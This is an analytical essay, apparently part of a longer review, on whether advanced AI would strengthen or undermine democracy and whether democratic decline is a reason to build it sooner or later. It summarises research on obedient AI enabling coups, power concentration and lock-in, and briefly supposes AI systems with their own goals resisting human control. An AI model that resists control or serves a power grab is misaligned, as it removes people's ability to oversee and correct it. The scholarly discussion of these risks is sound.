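The gap between the American and Chinese scores has narrowed because the American score fell. On V-Dem's LDI, the gap shrank by roughly a third, from about 0.8 before Trump's first term to 0.53 in 2025. On Freedom House's scale, it shrank only from 75 points to 72 in 2025. Even on the LDI, the American score is still closer to a perfect score than to China's.

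## Whether advanced AI would protect or weaken democracy

Anyone who wants advanced AI to arrive while the United States is still a democracy assumes that American democracy would survive it. There are good reasons to doubt this. Rulers have shared power partly because they needed people to work, fight and carry out orders, and advanced AI could do all three. There are also reasons to think that elections, courts and markets would adapt, as they did to industrialization. Nearly all of this argument is theoretical. Governments already use AI widely, but the published examples are little evidence of whether it has made them more repressive or less accountable.

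### A two-century trend

Ben Garfinkel set out his pessimistic case in 2021, starting with how rare democracy has been. The first states appeared about five thousand years ago, and kings, priests and other unelected rulers have governed for most of the time since. Some states in ancient Greece came close to full democracy for a couple of centuries, but small states with democratic features tended to lose them as they expanded or came under the influence of larger states. Democracy became common only in the past two hundred years, which nobody living in the year 1000 had reason to expect.

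Democracy has been spreading for about two hundred years, which is not long for a social trend, and other trends have reversed after about as long. Witch-hunting grew rapidly in Europe in the early sixteenth century, killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people, and had practically ended by the early eighteenth. But Christianity, Islam and states have lasted far longer without a reversal. These examples are a reason not to take democracy for granted, but they don't show how likely it is to reverse.

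### Why elites conceded the vote

To explain why democracy spread when it did, Garfinkel draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that elites resist democracy because voters may take their wealth, but accept it when the threat from voters falls or the threat of revolt grows.

Industrialization reduced what the rich stood to lose from democracy. A landowner's estate is easy to divide among the people who farm it, and the owner can't move it abroad. Dividing up a car factory would probably reduce its output, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also gained from some of what voters wanted, such as tax-funded schools that trained their workers. Industrialization also made revolt more dangerous to the rich, because crowds could gather more easily in cities, governments needed mass armies, and a strike at one firm could stop production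 at many others.

This explains why elites made concessions, but not why they conceded the vote when they could have handed out money. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, explain Acemoglu and Robinson's answer as a game between the rich and the poor, in which the rich can't make a believable promise. An example with invented numbers shows how it works:

1. The poor can threaten a revolt in only one year out of five. After allowing for the damage and the risk of failure, a revolt would be worth 6 a year to them.
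2. The rich offer to pay them 10 a year. Everyone knows that the payments will stop when the danger passes, so the offer is really worth an average of 2 a year, and the poor revolt.
3. If the rich concede the vote instead, the poor can tax them every year. Even if this brings in only 8 a year, it is better than revolting, and the rich avoid a revolution.

If automated police and surveillance reduced the value of revolt from 6 to 1, an occasional payment would be enough to prevent a revolt, and the rich would have no reason to concede the vote.

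Garfinkel expects full automation to weaken democracy. Strikes and resistance to conscription would achieve nothing if machines did the work and the fighting. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy, because most people might live on welfare payments and would have good reason to vote for higher taxes on the machines' owners. He suggests we may be living in a "valley" between industrialization and automation, a period when conditions happen to suit democracy.

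This argument has a gap, because refusing to grant the vote is easier than taking it back. Goldstein and Salib point out that taking it back requires either a coup or broad enough agreement to change the constitution. However, Bermeo's cases of executive aggrandizement show that an elected leader can make the vote worth much less without abolishing it.

### The four-in-five estimate

Garfinkel thinks that if at least a million people are alive in a thousand years and people still largely govern themselves, there is about a four-in-five chance that the share living in proper democracies will be substantially lower than it is today. These conditions exclude human extinction and a future in which AI is in control, so the estimate is not his overall probability that democracy will survive.

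He has warned against taking the figure too seriously. He had not worked out how the probability differs with and without transformative AI, although the automation argument applies only if such AI exists. He also doesn't predict that most people would be miserable. He notes that many people already live under dictatorships, and that the average resident of Hanoi does not see life there as a catastrophe.

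One critic objected to Garfinkel's choice of comparison. Democracy looks fragile next to five thousand years of dictatorship, but the critic suggested also asking how many trends that had lasted two centuries went on to last much longer. Garfinkel had given a few examples without counting, and history would contain plenty of reversals even if only 5 percent of such trends reversed. The critic preferred to stay closer to 50–50 until someone compiled a list. Garfinkel liked the idea, but warned that historians may have overlooked many short-lived trends, which would make the recorded ones look unusually durable.

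A simple rule, which Garfinkel doesn't use, gives almost the same figure as his. Suppose we are seeing democracy's rise at a random point in its total lifespan. If it has already lasted $t$ years, the chance that it will last at least another $T$ years is

$$P=\frac{t}{t+T}$$

Under this rule, a trend that has lasted 200 years has a 17 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 years, but a 95 percent chance of lasting another ten. A pessimistic long-term forecast is therefore compatible with little risk in the next decade. If the danger is near, it is because of automation, and that depends on whether Acemoglu and Robinson are right about why democracy spread.

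### Armies, schools and information

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arise and last, von Knebel (2026) argues that fear of revolt was probably not the main force behind democratization, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had about 15 guns per 100 people under Muammar Gaddafi, yet they needed NATO's air force to overthrow him. This is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, though, because the strikers and urban crowds in it relied more on numbers than on guns.

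Von Knebel finds it more plausible that governments extended the vote because they needed soldiers. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars, when governments were asking ordinary people to risk their lives and pay higher taxes. Employers' need for educated workers may also have helped. But the benefits of schooling take decades to appear and are spread widely, so a single factory owner had little reason to support it.

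The table lists conditions that may have helped democracies emerge or outperform autocracies. The doubts come from von Knebel and from Goldstein and Salib.

| What helped democracy | How AI could weaken it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Governments needed mass armies | Autonomous weapons replace soldiers | Governments may still need citizens' taxes to pay for wars |
| Employers needed educated workers | AI does skilled work | People may keep some well-paid jobs |
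| Growth reduced inequality | Profits go to the owners of AI and computing power | Studies disagree about AI's effect on inequality |
| Repression was costly | Surveillance and robots make it cheap | Cheap drones could also arm a government's opponents |
| Autocracies struggled to process information | AI analyses it centrally | Much of what planners need to know emerges only when people choose what to buy |
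| Democracies may have been more innovative | AI does the research under any regime | Studies disagree about whether democracies were more innovative |

Von Knebel describes two ways these changes could end a democracy. First, inequality makes redistribution more expensive for the rich, who then fight harder to block it and so increase inequality further. Second, leaders no longer need large armies of citizens and can suppress protest cheaply. The result might resemble the Gulf monarchies, which provide services to their citizens without letting them choose the government.

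Democracy has already survived the loss of one of the conditions in the table. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and many European countries have since done the same, without taking the vote away from anyone. But these governments still needed volunteers, workers and taxpayers, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if governments needed none of these. The only safeguard von Knebel recommends is careful monitoring for signs of autocratization over the next five to ten years. This might give warning but would not stop a government that was ready to act.

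### Orders that nobody can refuse

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, fears that future rulers won't depend on people who can abandon them, as Ukraine's security forces abandoned Viktor Yanukovych. He told Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders and officials can question a dubious instruction or carry it out slowly, so no leader can govern entirely alone. But developers could build AI systems that obey completely, and a president who replaced soldiers and officials with them would no longer need anyone's cooperation. The head of an AI company could also use such systems to manipulate democratic institutions or even attempt something like a coup.

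This could happen much sooner than the future Garfinkel describes. A ruler would need to automate only enough of the army, police and civil service to do without the people who might refuse orders, not the whole economy. Most citizens could still have jobs when it happened.

Davidson also worries about speed and secrecy. He thinks there is perhaps a 50 percent chance within five years of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. If the improvements came from better algorithms, an AI company would not need to build new data centres, so outsiders might not notice. The company might also keep its best systems for its own research, leaving a few hundred or a few thousand people in control of them. If events then moved ten times faster, a one-day delay in a government's decision would matter as much as a ten-day delay does now. Some people would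 want to give one leader the power to act quickly, which Davidson considers extremely dangerous.

He told Gultasli that governments should not replace officials with AI systems that obey every instruction. He also wants companies to disclose how they train their systems, the risks they have found and the safety tests they have run. He wants democracies to use AI to speed up their own work. For example, AI systems representing Britain and Germany could explore thousands of versions of an arms agreement in a day and leave the final decision to human leaders.

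The first of these safeguards is difficult because someone has to decide which orders an AI system will refuse. If the government decides, a president could have the restriction removed, but leaving the decision to the developer gives a private company a veto over the state. Disclosure would help outsiders notice either problem, but courts or legislators would still have to act on what they learned.

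### Too much state or too little

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that weak governments may be as dangerous as strong ones. It draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to restrain, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. A free society needs both an effective state and citizens able to push back against it, and AI could upset this balance in either direction.

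AI could strengthen the state by making it cheap to watch people. Police now usually review camera footage after someone reports a crime, but an AI system could analyse every camera continuously. Governments could then enforce laws that they have mostly ignored. In 2022, for example, an American regulator had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty intersections, which human drivers often do and seldom get a ticket for. A government that could detect every minor offence would have an excuse to punish almost any critic.

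AI could also concentrate power within the government. A welfare office now relies on many employees who use their own judgment. If one AI system handled every case, the few people who set its rules would make decisions that thousands of employees make now. This version of Davidson's concern could arise without anyone planning to seize power.

AI might instead weaken the state. People might use it to hide money, invent false identities or organise an insurgency. Private groups with better AI than the government might provide services more effectively, until citizens saw little reason to obey or fund the state.

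Bullock and colleagues also describe ways AI could improve democracy. It could help officials consider comments from millions of citizens, or give each citizen a "digital twin", a model of that person's preferences that could vote on questions the person has no time to study. They worry that someone might manipulate these twins, that the twins might represent their owners' preferences inaccurately, and that people might lose something valuable by no longer taking part in politics themselves.

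Their proposed safeguards include privacy technology, research into how AI systems reach decisions, human supervision of automated agencies, and oversight by elected officials. They also suggest trying new arrangements locally first. Some of these conflict. Strong encryption protects dissidents from the police, but also money launderers, so whether a country needs more of it depends on which kind of Leviathan it is closer to. Most of the safeguards also require a government to limit its own power. A healthy democracy might agree to that, but a leader who is already dismissing inspectors and ignoring judges probably would not.

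### The case that democracy can adapt

Goldstein and Salib think that pessimists underestimate democratic institutions. They compare these pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw that industrialization was pushing down wages and concentrating wealth, and predicted a crisis. Instead, wages rose, and elected governments broke up monopolies and created welfare states. Nobody could have predicted the details, but markets and elections let societies find solutions as they went. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because nineteenth-century workers could put pressure on employers by striking, since employers needed their labor.

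The main part of their argument comes from selectorate theory, which explains government spending by how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a government has 1,000 to spend in a country of 1,000 people. A dictator who needs ten supporters can pay each of them 100. A leader who needs 501 votes could pay each of those voters only about 2, and would do better to spend the money on something like clean water, which might be worth 5 to each person. This reasoning doesn't require voters to be useful to the economy, so democratic leaders would have the same reason to provide public goods if no voter had a job.

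But this works only if leaders still need votes to stay in power. Davidson fears that obedient AI would let them ignore an election result, and selectorate theory can't rule that out, because it takes as given how many supporters a leader needs.

Goldstein and Salib also respond to the claim by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) that a state living on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. The claim draws on research into "rentier states", such as the Gulf monarchies. They reply that the theory applies to states whose income comes from abroad and needs few citizens to produce it. A Gulf state owns the oil itself, but if private citizens owned the AI, the government would depend on them for taxes, and they could threaten to stop production. If a single company owned all of it, voters could tax or nationalise it.

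The reply is convincing for a country where many people own AI. Where only a few do, only those few have the power to withhold taxes, and ordinary voters have to rely on elections. Goldstein and Salib accept that democracy might work very differently depending on whether the government owned one dominant system, several companies competed, or everyone had access to cheap systems. They cite Norway, where the state largely controls the oil industry and the government remains responsive to voters. But Norway was already an established democracy when it found its oil. Its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive sudden wealth, which is less reassuring for a country whose institutions are weakening.

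The threat of revolt might persist even with advanced AI, but this is not very reassuring for democracy. Technology could give ordinary people access to more destructive weapons, but a weapon that lets a small group threaten the state doesn't give the majority more influence. AI systems might also have goals of their own and demand a share of the wealth, although developers are trying to prevent them from resisting human control. The more developers succeed, the less a ruler would have to fear from disobedient AI, and the more it matters who controls it.

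Goldstein and Salib are also sceptical of lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued that advanced AI could preserve an institution's values for a very long time, but they assumed that the institution already dominated the world militarily and economically. No institution has ever done so, and regular elections, divided powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent it. This is a fair criticism of treating lock-in as purely technical, but it doesn't show that lock-in is unlikely, because those protections apply within a country and would not stop one country from dominating the others. Davidson considers it possible that the United States will gain near-unilateral control of the most powerful AI.

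Elections also let voters correct mistakes. To do this, voters don't need to know which policy is best, only that things are going badly. Goldstein and Salib think this ability to correct mistakes will matter more as the future becomes harder to predict. But if Davidson is right about the pace of change, an irreversible mistake could happen between elections.

People might also remain more useful than pessimists expect. If there is more valuable work than AI systems can do, it will make sense for people to do some of it, even if AI would do it better, just as a lawyer may employ a typist who types more slowly than the lawyer does. Wages could then be very high, but they would fall if AI could do all the valuable work, or if AI competed with people for scarce necessities such as energy.

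Goldstein and Salib think today's institutions would have to change to cope with advanced AI. If AI systems could vote, for example, anyone with enough computing power could create millions of loyal voters and win an election. They suggest denying the vote to systems that only follow a person's wishes, since letting them vote would count that person twice. For AI systems with preferences of their own, a constitution could cap their share of the vote or limit how many copies anyone may make.

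### What governments have done with AI so far

The examples in these works mostly show that governments are adopting AI, not how it affects citizens' freedom. In 2023 the US government began an inventory of its uses of AI and collected more than 1,000, from forecasting crop yields to analysing crime patterns. According to Bullock and colleagues, most produced or simplified data or supported human decisions. None involved AI agents carrying out varied and complex tasks on their own.

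Bullock and colleagues describe a field study in which a model identified fraudulent companies for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the department was slow and inconsistent in acting on the results because it had no clear procedure for doing so. Better information does not make a state more effective unless officials use it, so slowness like this may delay both the benefits and the dangers that theorists expect from AI.

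The other example is a US Internal Revenue Service system that automatically starts audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners. It selected these claims because they were simple enough for its fixed rules to handle, and Black single mothers faced a disproportionate share of the audits as a result. The system was much cruder than modern AI, and Bullock and colleagues hope that more capable systems would consider people's circumstances and could also examine the complicated returns of the rich. The case still shows that automation can shift the burden of enforcement onto people with little power, even if nobody intends it.

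X, formerly Twitter, offers a more hopeful example, although a company runs it rather than a government. Its Community Notes feature lets users add corrections to posts and favours notes that people with different political views find helpful. Anyone can inspect the algorithm. Bullock and his co-authors present this as evidence that a large automated system can be open to public scrutiny.

Davidson told Gultasli that in 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos from wide release because it was so good at hacking, and shared it mainly with American companies. To his knowledge, the US government was the only government with direct access. Anthropic had a good safety reason, but the restriction left other democracies dependent on an American company and the American government for access to one of the most powerful AI systems.

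## Whether the trend supports building advanced AI sooner

The decline in democracy ratings is a weak reason to hurry advanced AI. If the decline since the peak continued at the same rate, V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) would fall by 0.016 to 0.043 during a five-year delay, and a recovery in one large country could offset most of that. Some current forecasts also place advanced AI so close to the end of Donald Trump's presidency that the next American election may matter more than the trend. Few people in the debate over AI timing argue from democratic decline, and those who oppose a delay mostly do so for other reasons.

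### The argument

The case for hurrying has four premises:

1. Democracy is declining.
2. It would go on declining while the world waited for advanced AI.
3. The political conditions in which advanced AI arrives will last for a very long time.
4. An earlier arrival would preserve better conditions than a later one.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who is 70 percent confident in each, and treats them as independent, should be 24 percent confident that all four are true ($0.7^4$).

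The easiest claim to accept is that democracy is declining, at least modestly. The LDI has fallen under every weighting, although countable facts such as election results show a smaller decline or none. But the argument for building advanced AI sooner requires evidence that the few governments in control of the first systems would be less democratic later than earlier. A worldwide decline doesn't establish this, because most governments will have no say over those systems.

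### Who argues this way

The closest thing to a statement of the argument is a short passage by the blogger Scott Alexander, written in 2023 about a debate on pausing AI. He put the risk that AI would destroy the world at about 20 percent. He thought that without AI, humanity would more likely than not be dead or in a decline like Venezuela's within a hundred years. He considered engineered pandemics the most likely cause, and a mix of economic stagnation, falling birth rates and rising totalitarianism the next most likely.

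Even these figures imply only a small cost for a short delay. If the risk is 50 percent over a century and the same every year, the yearly risk $h$ satisfies

$$(1-h)^{100}=0.5$$

which gives about 0.7 percent a year, or 3.4 percent over five years. Politics accounts for only part of that. Alexander also expected the problems to take a few generations to become critical, so the risk in the next five years should be lower still. He did not conclude that anyone should hurry, and thought that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without raising the risk of social collapse too much.

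In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander has since presented a plan for a much longer delay. The plan comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a more detailed case for speed, but it is about death and not about politics. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and raise the average person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If the only alternative is never to build it, launching it now increases expected lifespan as long as the probability $p$ that it kills everyone satisfies

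$$(1-p)\times 1400>40$$

which is true for any $p$ below about 97 percent. He then allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, and asks how long people should wait. If the risk starts at 20 percent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, the best wait is more than nine years.

The harm from waiting in these models is that people keep dying, at a rate of about one in forty a year. The models do not include the level of democracy. Politics affects them indirectly, because Bostrom thinks AI systems just short of superintelligence might destabilise governments or lead to a major war. In one scenario, if such dangers double the death rate, the best wait falls from 1.3 years to under seven months.

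Bostrom also lists political ways a pause could backfire. A government might exempt military projects from the ban, which would reduce democratic oversight and make an AI-assisted coup easier. Enforcing the ban might require a control apparatus that moved society toward totalitarianism. These dangers would come from the pause itself, so they would be just as serious if democracy ratings had been rising for twenty years. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves the long-term future for later work. An argument about lock-in mostly concerns people who haven't been born yet, so his results don't settle it.

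Matthew Barnett opposes an indefinite pause partly because he fears it would lead to tyranny. He argues that any country that broke a worldwide ban could become enormously rich. The price of computing has halved every two to three years, so even a ban that made hardware about ten times as expensive might stop working within a decade. He thinks enforcing it for longer would probably take a global police state. Barnett also objects that living people would lose wealth and medical progress. He is much less sure about a brief pause.

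When a reader told Barnett that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely, he replied that about 26 percent of people already lived in closed autocracies. That figure is a good reason to take dictatorship seriously, but it measures how common dictatorship is, not whether it is spreading. The reader argued that governments would abandon a pause before accepting totalitarian enforcement. If the reader is right, Barnett's argument shows that a very long pause would fail, which is less frightening than a pause that leads to totalitarianism.

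Other critics of a pause expect it to slow safety research, move AI development to less careful countries, or end in a sudden jump in capability because chips would have improved in the meantime. The researcher Carl Shulman told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a pause would do much more good later, when clear evidence of AI's abilities would create the political will for strong measures. He worries that a voluntary pause now would use up the chance to pause then. None of these objections depends on a decline in democracy.

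People who start from democratic decline often reach a different conclusion. In *Benton's quick takes*, Benton finds it plausible that protecting liberal democracy in America is the most important issue, because an authoritarian America would leave little hope of international cooperation on AI safety. Another participant in these online debates, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, supports a pause partly to allow more time to prevent AI from bringing totalitarianism back.

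The argument that democratic decline is a reason to build advanced AI sooner is more a background worry in the debate than a position anyone has worked out. It could still be right, and the harm from delay can be estimated.

### What five more years would cost

The simplest estimate draws a straight line from each average's peak to its 2025 level and extends it. For the population-weighted average, the peak was 0.39 in 2003 and the fall since then is 30 percent, so the yearly loss is

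$$\frac{0.39\times 0.30}{22}\approx 0.005$$

| Average LDI | Peak year | Yearly loss | Five-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries count equally | 2012 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| Weighted by population | 2003 | 0.005 | 0.027 | 0.053 |
| Weighted by GDP | 2000 | 0.009 | 0.043 | 0.086 |

These amounts are small. V-Dem puts the American score for electoral democracy in 2025 between 0.69 and 0.79, a range more than twice as wide as the largest five-year loss.

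The straight line is also doubtful evidence, because its slope depends on the starting year. A line that starts at the highest point has to slope downward. The country average is back at its 1995 level, so a line from 1995 would be flat and a delay would appear to do no harm. A line from 1978 would be flat for the population-weighted average. Only the GDP-weighted average was not at its current level in any earlier year of the past half-century, and part of its fall reflects China's economic growth.

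The trend line also cannot continue indefinitely. It would take the GDP-weighted average to zero in about 2069, which would require every country to score worse than China does today.

A straight line also spreads sudden changes over many years. The American LDI fell by 0.18 in 2025. The United States produces between about 15 and 26 percent of the world's output, depending on whether the figures adjust for price differences between countries, so its fall lowered the GDP-weighted average by roughly 0.03 to 0.05. The line predicts about that much decline over five years. Extending the line therefore assumes, in part, that drops like the one in 2025 will keep happening.

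A recovery could turn the loss into a gain. Suppose that an average falls by $d$ a year for the first $k$ years of a delay lasting $T$ years, and then rises at the same pace. The total change is

$$d\,(T-2k)$$

If the average fell by 0.005 a year for two more years and then rose by 0.005 a year for three, it would end a five-year delay 0.005 higher than it started. When decline and recovery are equally fast, the average ends higher if recovery takes up more than half of the delay.

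Recovery in one large country can be enough to reverse a fall in a weighted average. Nord and colleagues report that Brazil's turnaround in 2023 noticeably raised the population-weighted average for Latin America and the Caribbean, until declines in Argentina, Mexico and Peru began to lower it again. If the United States returned to its 2023 score of 0.79, the GDP-weighted world average would rise by 0.03 to 0.06, which would cancel most or all of its five-year loss. The population-weighted world average would rise by only 0.009, a third of its five-year loss.

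It is much less clear how likely such recoveries are. Studies of past declines found that anywhere from 16 to 70 percent reversed, depending on which cases they counted. If a country would gain 0.05 during the delay by recovering and lose 0.05 otherwise, it would lose 0.034 on average at the lower rate and gain 0.02 at the higher rate. The evidence on recoveries therefore doesn't settle whether a delay would help or harm.

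An average may also be the wrong measure. For someone worried about lock-in, a loss of a few hundredths probably matters less than the chance that a country leading in AI stops being a democracy. At the recent breakdown rate of about 2 percent a year, the risk over five years would be about 10 percent. For a rich, old democracy the yearly risk is lower, and at 0.5 percent the five-year risk would be about 2.5 percent. This is the strongest argument for hurrying, because a small chance of permanent dictatorship could outweigh a lot of ordinary political improvement. But it supports hurrying only if advanced AI would make a democracy safer. If AI would make a takeover easier, an earlier arrival would bring that danger forward. Any political loss from waiting would also have to be weighed against the safety gained.

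### Whether hurrying would capture better conditions

The third premise, that conditions at arrival will last, makes timing more important but doesn't show whether sooner or later is better. If advanced AI does not make political arrangements permanent, a country that gets it under a bad government can recover afterwards, and a difference of a few years matters little. If it does make them permanent, rushing is also dangerous, because the conditions of 2000 or 2012 are already gone. Advanced AI that arrived now would preserve a world in which American democracy is, by V-Dem's scores, at its weakest in sixty years.

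Hurrying could also make those conditions worse. Tom Davidson's proposals for preventing an AI-assisted coup, such as limits on replacing officials with obedient AI systems, need time to become law. A government racing to build advanced AI first has reasons to postpone them and keep its projects secret. Advanced AI might then arrive when countries are slightly more democratic than they would be later, but before they have the protections that matter most for AI.

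Some political conditions may improve during a delay even as democracy scores fall. Shulman expects the will to regulate AI to grow as its abilities become obvious. Turning that will into regulation depends on legislatures and courts that can act on the evidence, so his view is less reassuring if those institutions are losing power. But the natural response would be to write the safeguards sooner, while the institutions still work. Building advanced AI sooner would leave them less time to do that.

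If advanced AI is one or two years away, even an all-out effort might bring it forward by only a few months. On the straight-line trend, the LDI falls by only 0.002 to 0.004 in half a year. The argument for building it sooner would have made more sense when most people expected advanced AI to take decades, and it still has some force against proposals to ban it for a generation. Over thirty years, the GDP-weighted line gives a loss of about 0.26, which would be a political disaster, but a straight line is least reliable for forecasts that far ahead.

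### One election against a twenty-year trend

AI Futures Project researchers assumed in their scenario that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the group's newer forecasts are earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every author thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026).

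Trump's term ends in January 2029. If advanced AI would otherwise arrive in mid-2028, a delay of about seven months would put it under the next president. If it would otherwise arrive at the start of 2027, the delay would have to be two years.

| Advanced AI arrives | American president | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 to January 2029 | Trump | Democratic majorities in both chambers |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | Winner of the 2028 election | Unknown |

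Bright Line Watch's experts rated American democracy at 60 out of 100 in July 2026. Their forecasts for 2032 range from 49 under a Republican endorsed by Trump to 72 under a Democrat, a gap of 23 percent of the scale. By comparison, the steepest linear trend in the LDI amounts to a change of about 4 percent of that index's scale over five years. The two scales measure somewhat different things, but the difference is large enough that the choice of president probably matters more than the trend.

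Those forecasts also show what someone would have to believe in order to prefer the present. Suppose that the next president will be either a Democrat or a Republican whom Trump has endorsed, and that the second has a probability $q$ of winning. Waiting leaves the expected rating unchanged if

$$49q+72(1-q)=60$$

which gives $q\approx 0.52$. Waiting would improve American democracy on average unless the endorsed Republican is more likely than not to win. If a Republican without Trump's endorsement might also win (the forecast is then 67), the case for waiting gets slightly better.

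This calculation is rough because the experts' forecasts are for 2032 rather than the first months of a new presidency, and their earlier forecasts were too pessimistic. Averaging also obscures the risk that matters most to people who fear lock-in. They might reasonably prefer a guaranteed 60 to a gamble between 49 and 72 if they thought a country at 49 was close to losing free elections.

The conclusion is similar if advanced AI arrives later. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* places much of the probability of its arrival in the 2029–2033 presidential term, and therefore recommends that people concerned about AI safety put time into choosing the candidates. It considers the objection that drawing politicians' attention to AI could help them concentrate power, but replies that the government will notice AI's potential anyway, which makes electing a trustworthy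 government more important. On this view, it is easier to change who wins office than when advanced AI arrives.

### The argument for waiting

If the democratic decline is temporary or comes mainly from the governments now in power, the fear of lock-in is instead a reason to build advanced AI later, after those governments have gone.

There is some evidence that democratic declines can reverse. Democracies that recovered from a decline usually began to do so within four to six years of its start. The latest American decline began after 2023, so a recovery that followed this pattern would begin between about 2027 and 2030. The new Congress and the presidential election both fall in that period. Hungarian voters have already removed the government that made their country the best-known case of backsliding. Nord and colleagues also find that about 70 percent of autocracies that start to democratize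 succeed.

There is also considerable evidence against delaying AI in the hope that democracies will recover. Only 5 percent of the world's people live in countries that are democratizing, down from 11 percent in 2005, and Nord and colleagues describe the past fifteen years as a period of stagnation for democratization. Recoveries are often fragile. China has no election that could replace its government, so waiting for an American recovery would not change how China is ruled. Existing AI will also keep improving during most kinds of delay, and it may help rulers watch their opponents or replace officials before more advanced systems arrive.

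A good deal depends on who does the delaying. Bostrom compares three ways of doing it, and the political risks differ:

- The leading developer can slow down by itself and use up its lead on extra safety work. This needs no new government powers and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks that any lead is only a few months, which might be enough to get past January 2029 from the autumn of 2028 but not from 2027.
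- A single government can impose a moratorium. It could last much longer, but an exemption for national security would leave the most powerful AI with the army and the intelligence services. That would be a poor result for anyone who wanted to wait because they distrusted the government.
- Several governments can agree on a ban and inspect one another. If the ban covered military projects, it would avoid that danger, but the system for enforcing it could become oppressive.

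For a delay of a year or two, the argument for waiting seems somewhat stronger than the argument for hurrying, because it relies on a fixed date by which a president must leave office rather than on extrapolating from twenty years of democracy scores. It could still easily fail, because a successor might be worse, and someone confident of that has a reason to want advanced AI before 2029. Over ten or twenty years, neither side has a reliable forecast.

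### Whether the public has changed or only its leaders

How quickly a democracy recovers probably depends on whether its voters still care about democracy. The American political scientist Larry Bartels thinks leaders are mainly to blame for democratic backsliding. In *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), he used surveys from the first two decades of this century to test whether a wave of populism had swept Europe. He found that public opinion had been remarkably stable, including on immigration, trust in politicians and satisfaction with democracy. In his account, the Hungarians and Poles who elected Fidesz and Law and Justice were voting for what looked like conventional conservative parties, not for authoritarian rule, and the parties then used their time in office to entrench themselves.

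If Bartels is right, institutions can get worse while the public's values stay much the same. This helps the argument for waiting, since voters who still want democracy may support a government that repairs it. It also weakens the idea that a later generation would give advanced AI worse values. Courts and legislatures matter most if the danger is a ruler who uses AI to stay in power, while public values matter more if people will one day have to decide collectively what AI systems should aim for. A fall in the LDI is evidence about institutions but provides very little evidence about public values.

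A recent study by European Movement International looks less reassuring, since it found that only about a third of Europeans consistently supported democracy. But one survey can't show a decline, because the share might have been just as low twenty years ago. Bartels's comparison over time is better evidence of whether support has fallen, although it covers only Europe and ends before the most recent changes. Even on Bartels's account, voters bear some responsibility, since Fidesz won three more elections after Hungarians had seen how it governed.

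Bad institutions may change people's values if they last long enough. Barnett gives the example of East Germany, where communist rule affected political culture so deeply that people there still vote differently from western Germans more than thirty years after reunification. He uses it to warn that a police state set up to enforce a pause could do damage that outlasts the pause. The same reasoning applies to a long period of ordinary backsliding. But East Germans lived under communism for about forty years, and a delay of two or five years is unlikely to change a country's values that much.

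### Arriving sooner and arriving first

People often support faster AI development because they want democracies to get advanced AI before autocracies do. That is a separate argument from the one about democratic decline. It concerns the order in which countries get the technology, and the date can change without affecting the order. Suppose that American developers would reach advanced AI in 2028 and Chinese developers in 2030:

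| What happens | United States | China | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2028 | 2030 | United States |
| Both speed up by a year | 2027 | 2029 | United States |
| Both wait three years | 2031 | 2033 | United States |
| Only the United States waits three years | 2031 | 2030 | China |
| Export controls slow China by two years | 2028 | 2032 | United States |

A joint delay keeps the United States ahead, which is one attraction of the agreement in *AI 2040*. A delay by the United States alone is safe only if it is shorter than the American lead. Export controls widen that lead without making advanced AI arrive sooner. The race is therefore a good argument against a long unilateral pause, but not against a joint delay.

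The race argument doesn't need a trend in democracy either. It rests on the present difference between the two governments, which is still very large by V-Dem's scores (0.57 to 0.04). The argument would be stronger if American democracy had been stable for fifty years, because decline makes an American victory less valuable. One participant in the online debate concluded in 2025 that the United States might soon stop being a democracy, and that people who fear authoritarian control of AI should reconsider whether to help it lead. The midterm elections of 2026 make that forecast look too pessimistic, but greater fear for American democracy does weaken the reason to want the American government to win the race.

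*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists foreign control and domestic takeover as separate futures. In the first, AI shifts the balance of power so that authoritarian countries can control democracies. In the second, a few people take over a country that is now democratic. This could happen because bad actors use AI, or because wealth becomes so unequal that a permanent upper class, perhaps made rich by AI, holds most of the political power. Getting advanced AI before China would help with the foreign threat but would not help prevent a takeover at home, and a race that left less time for safeguards could make one easier.
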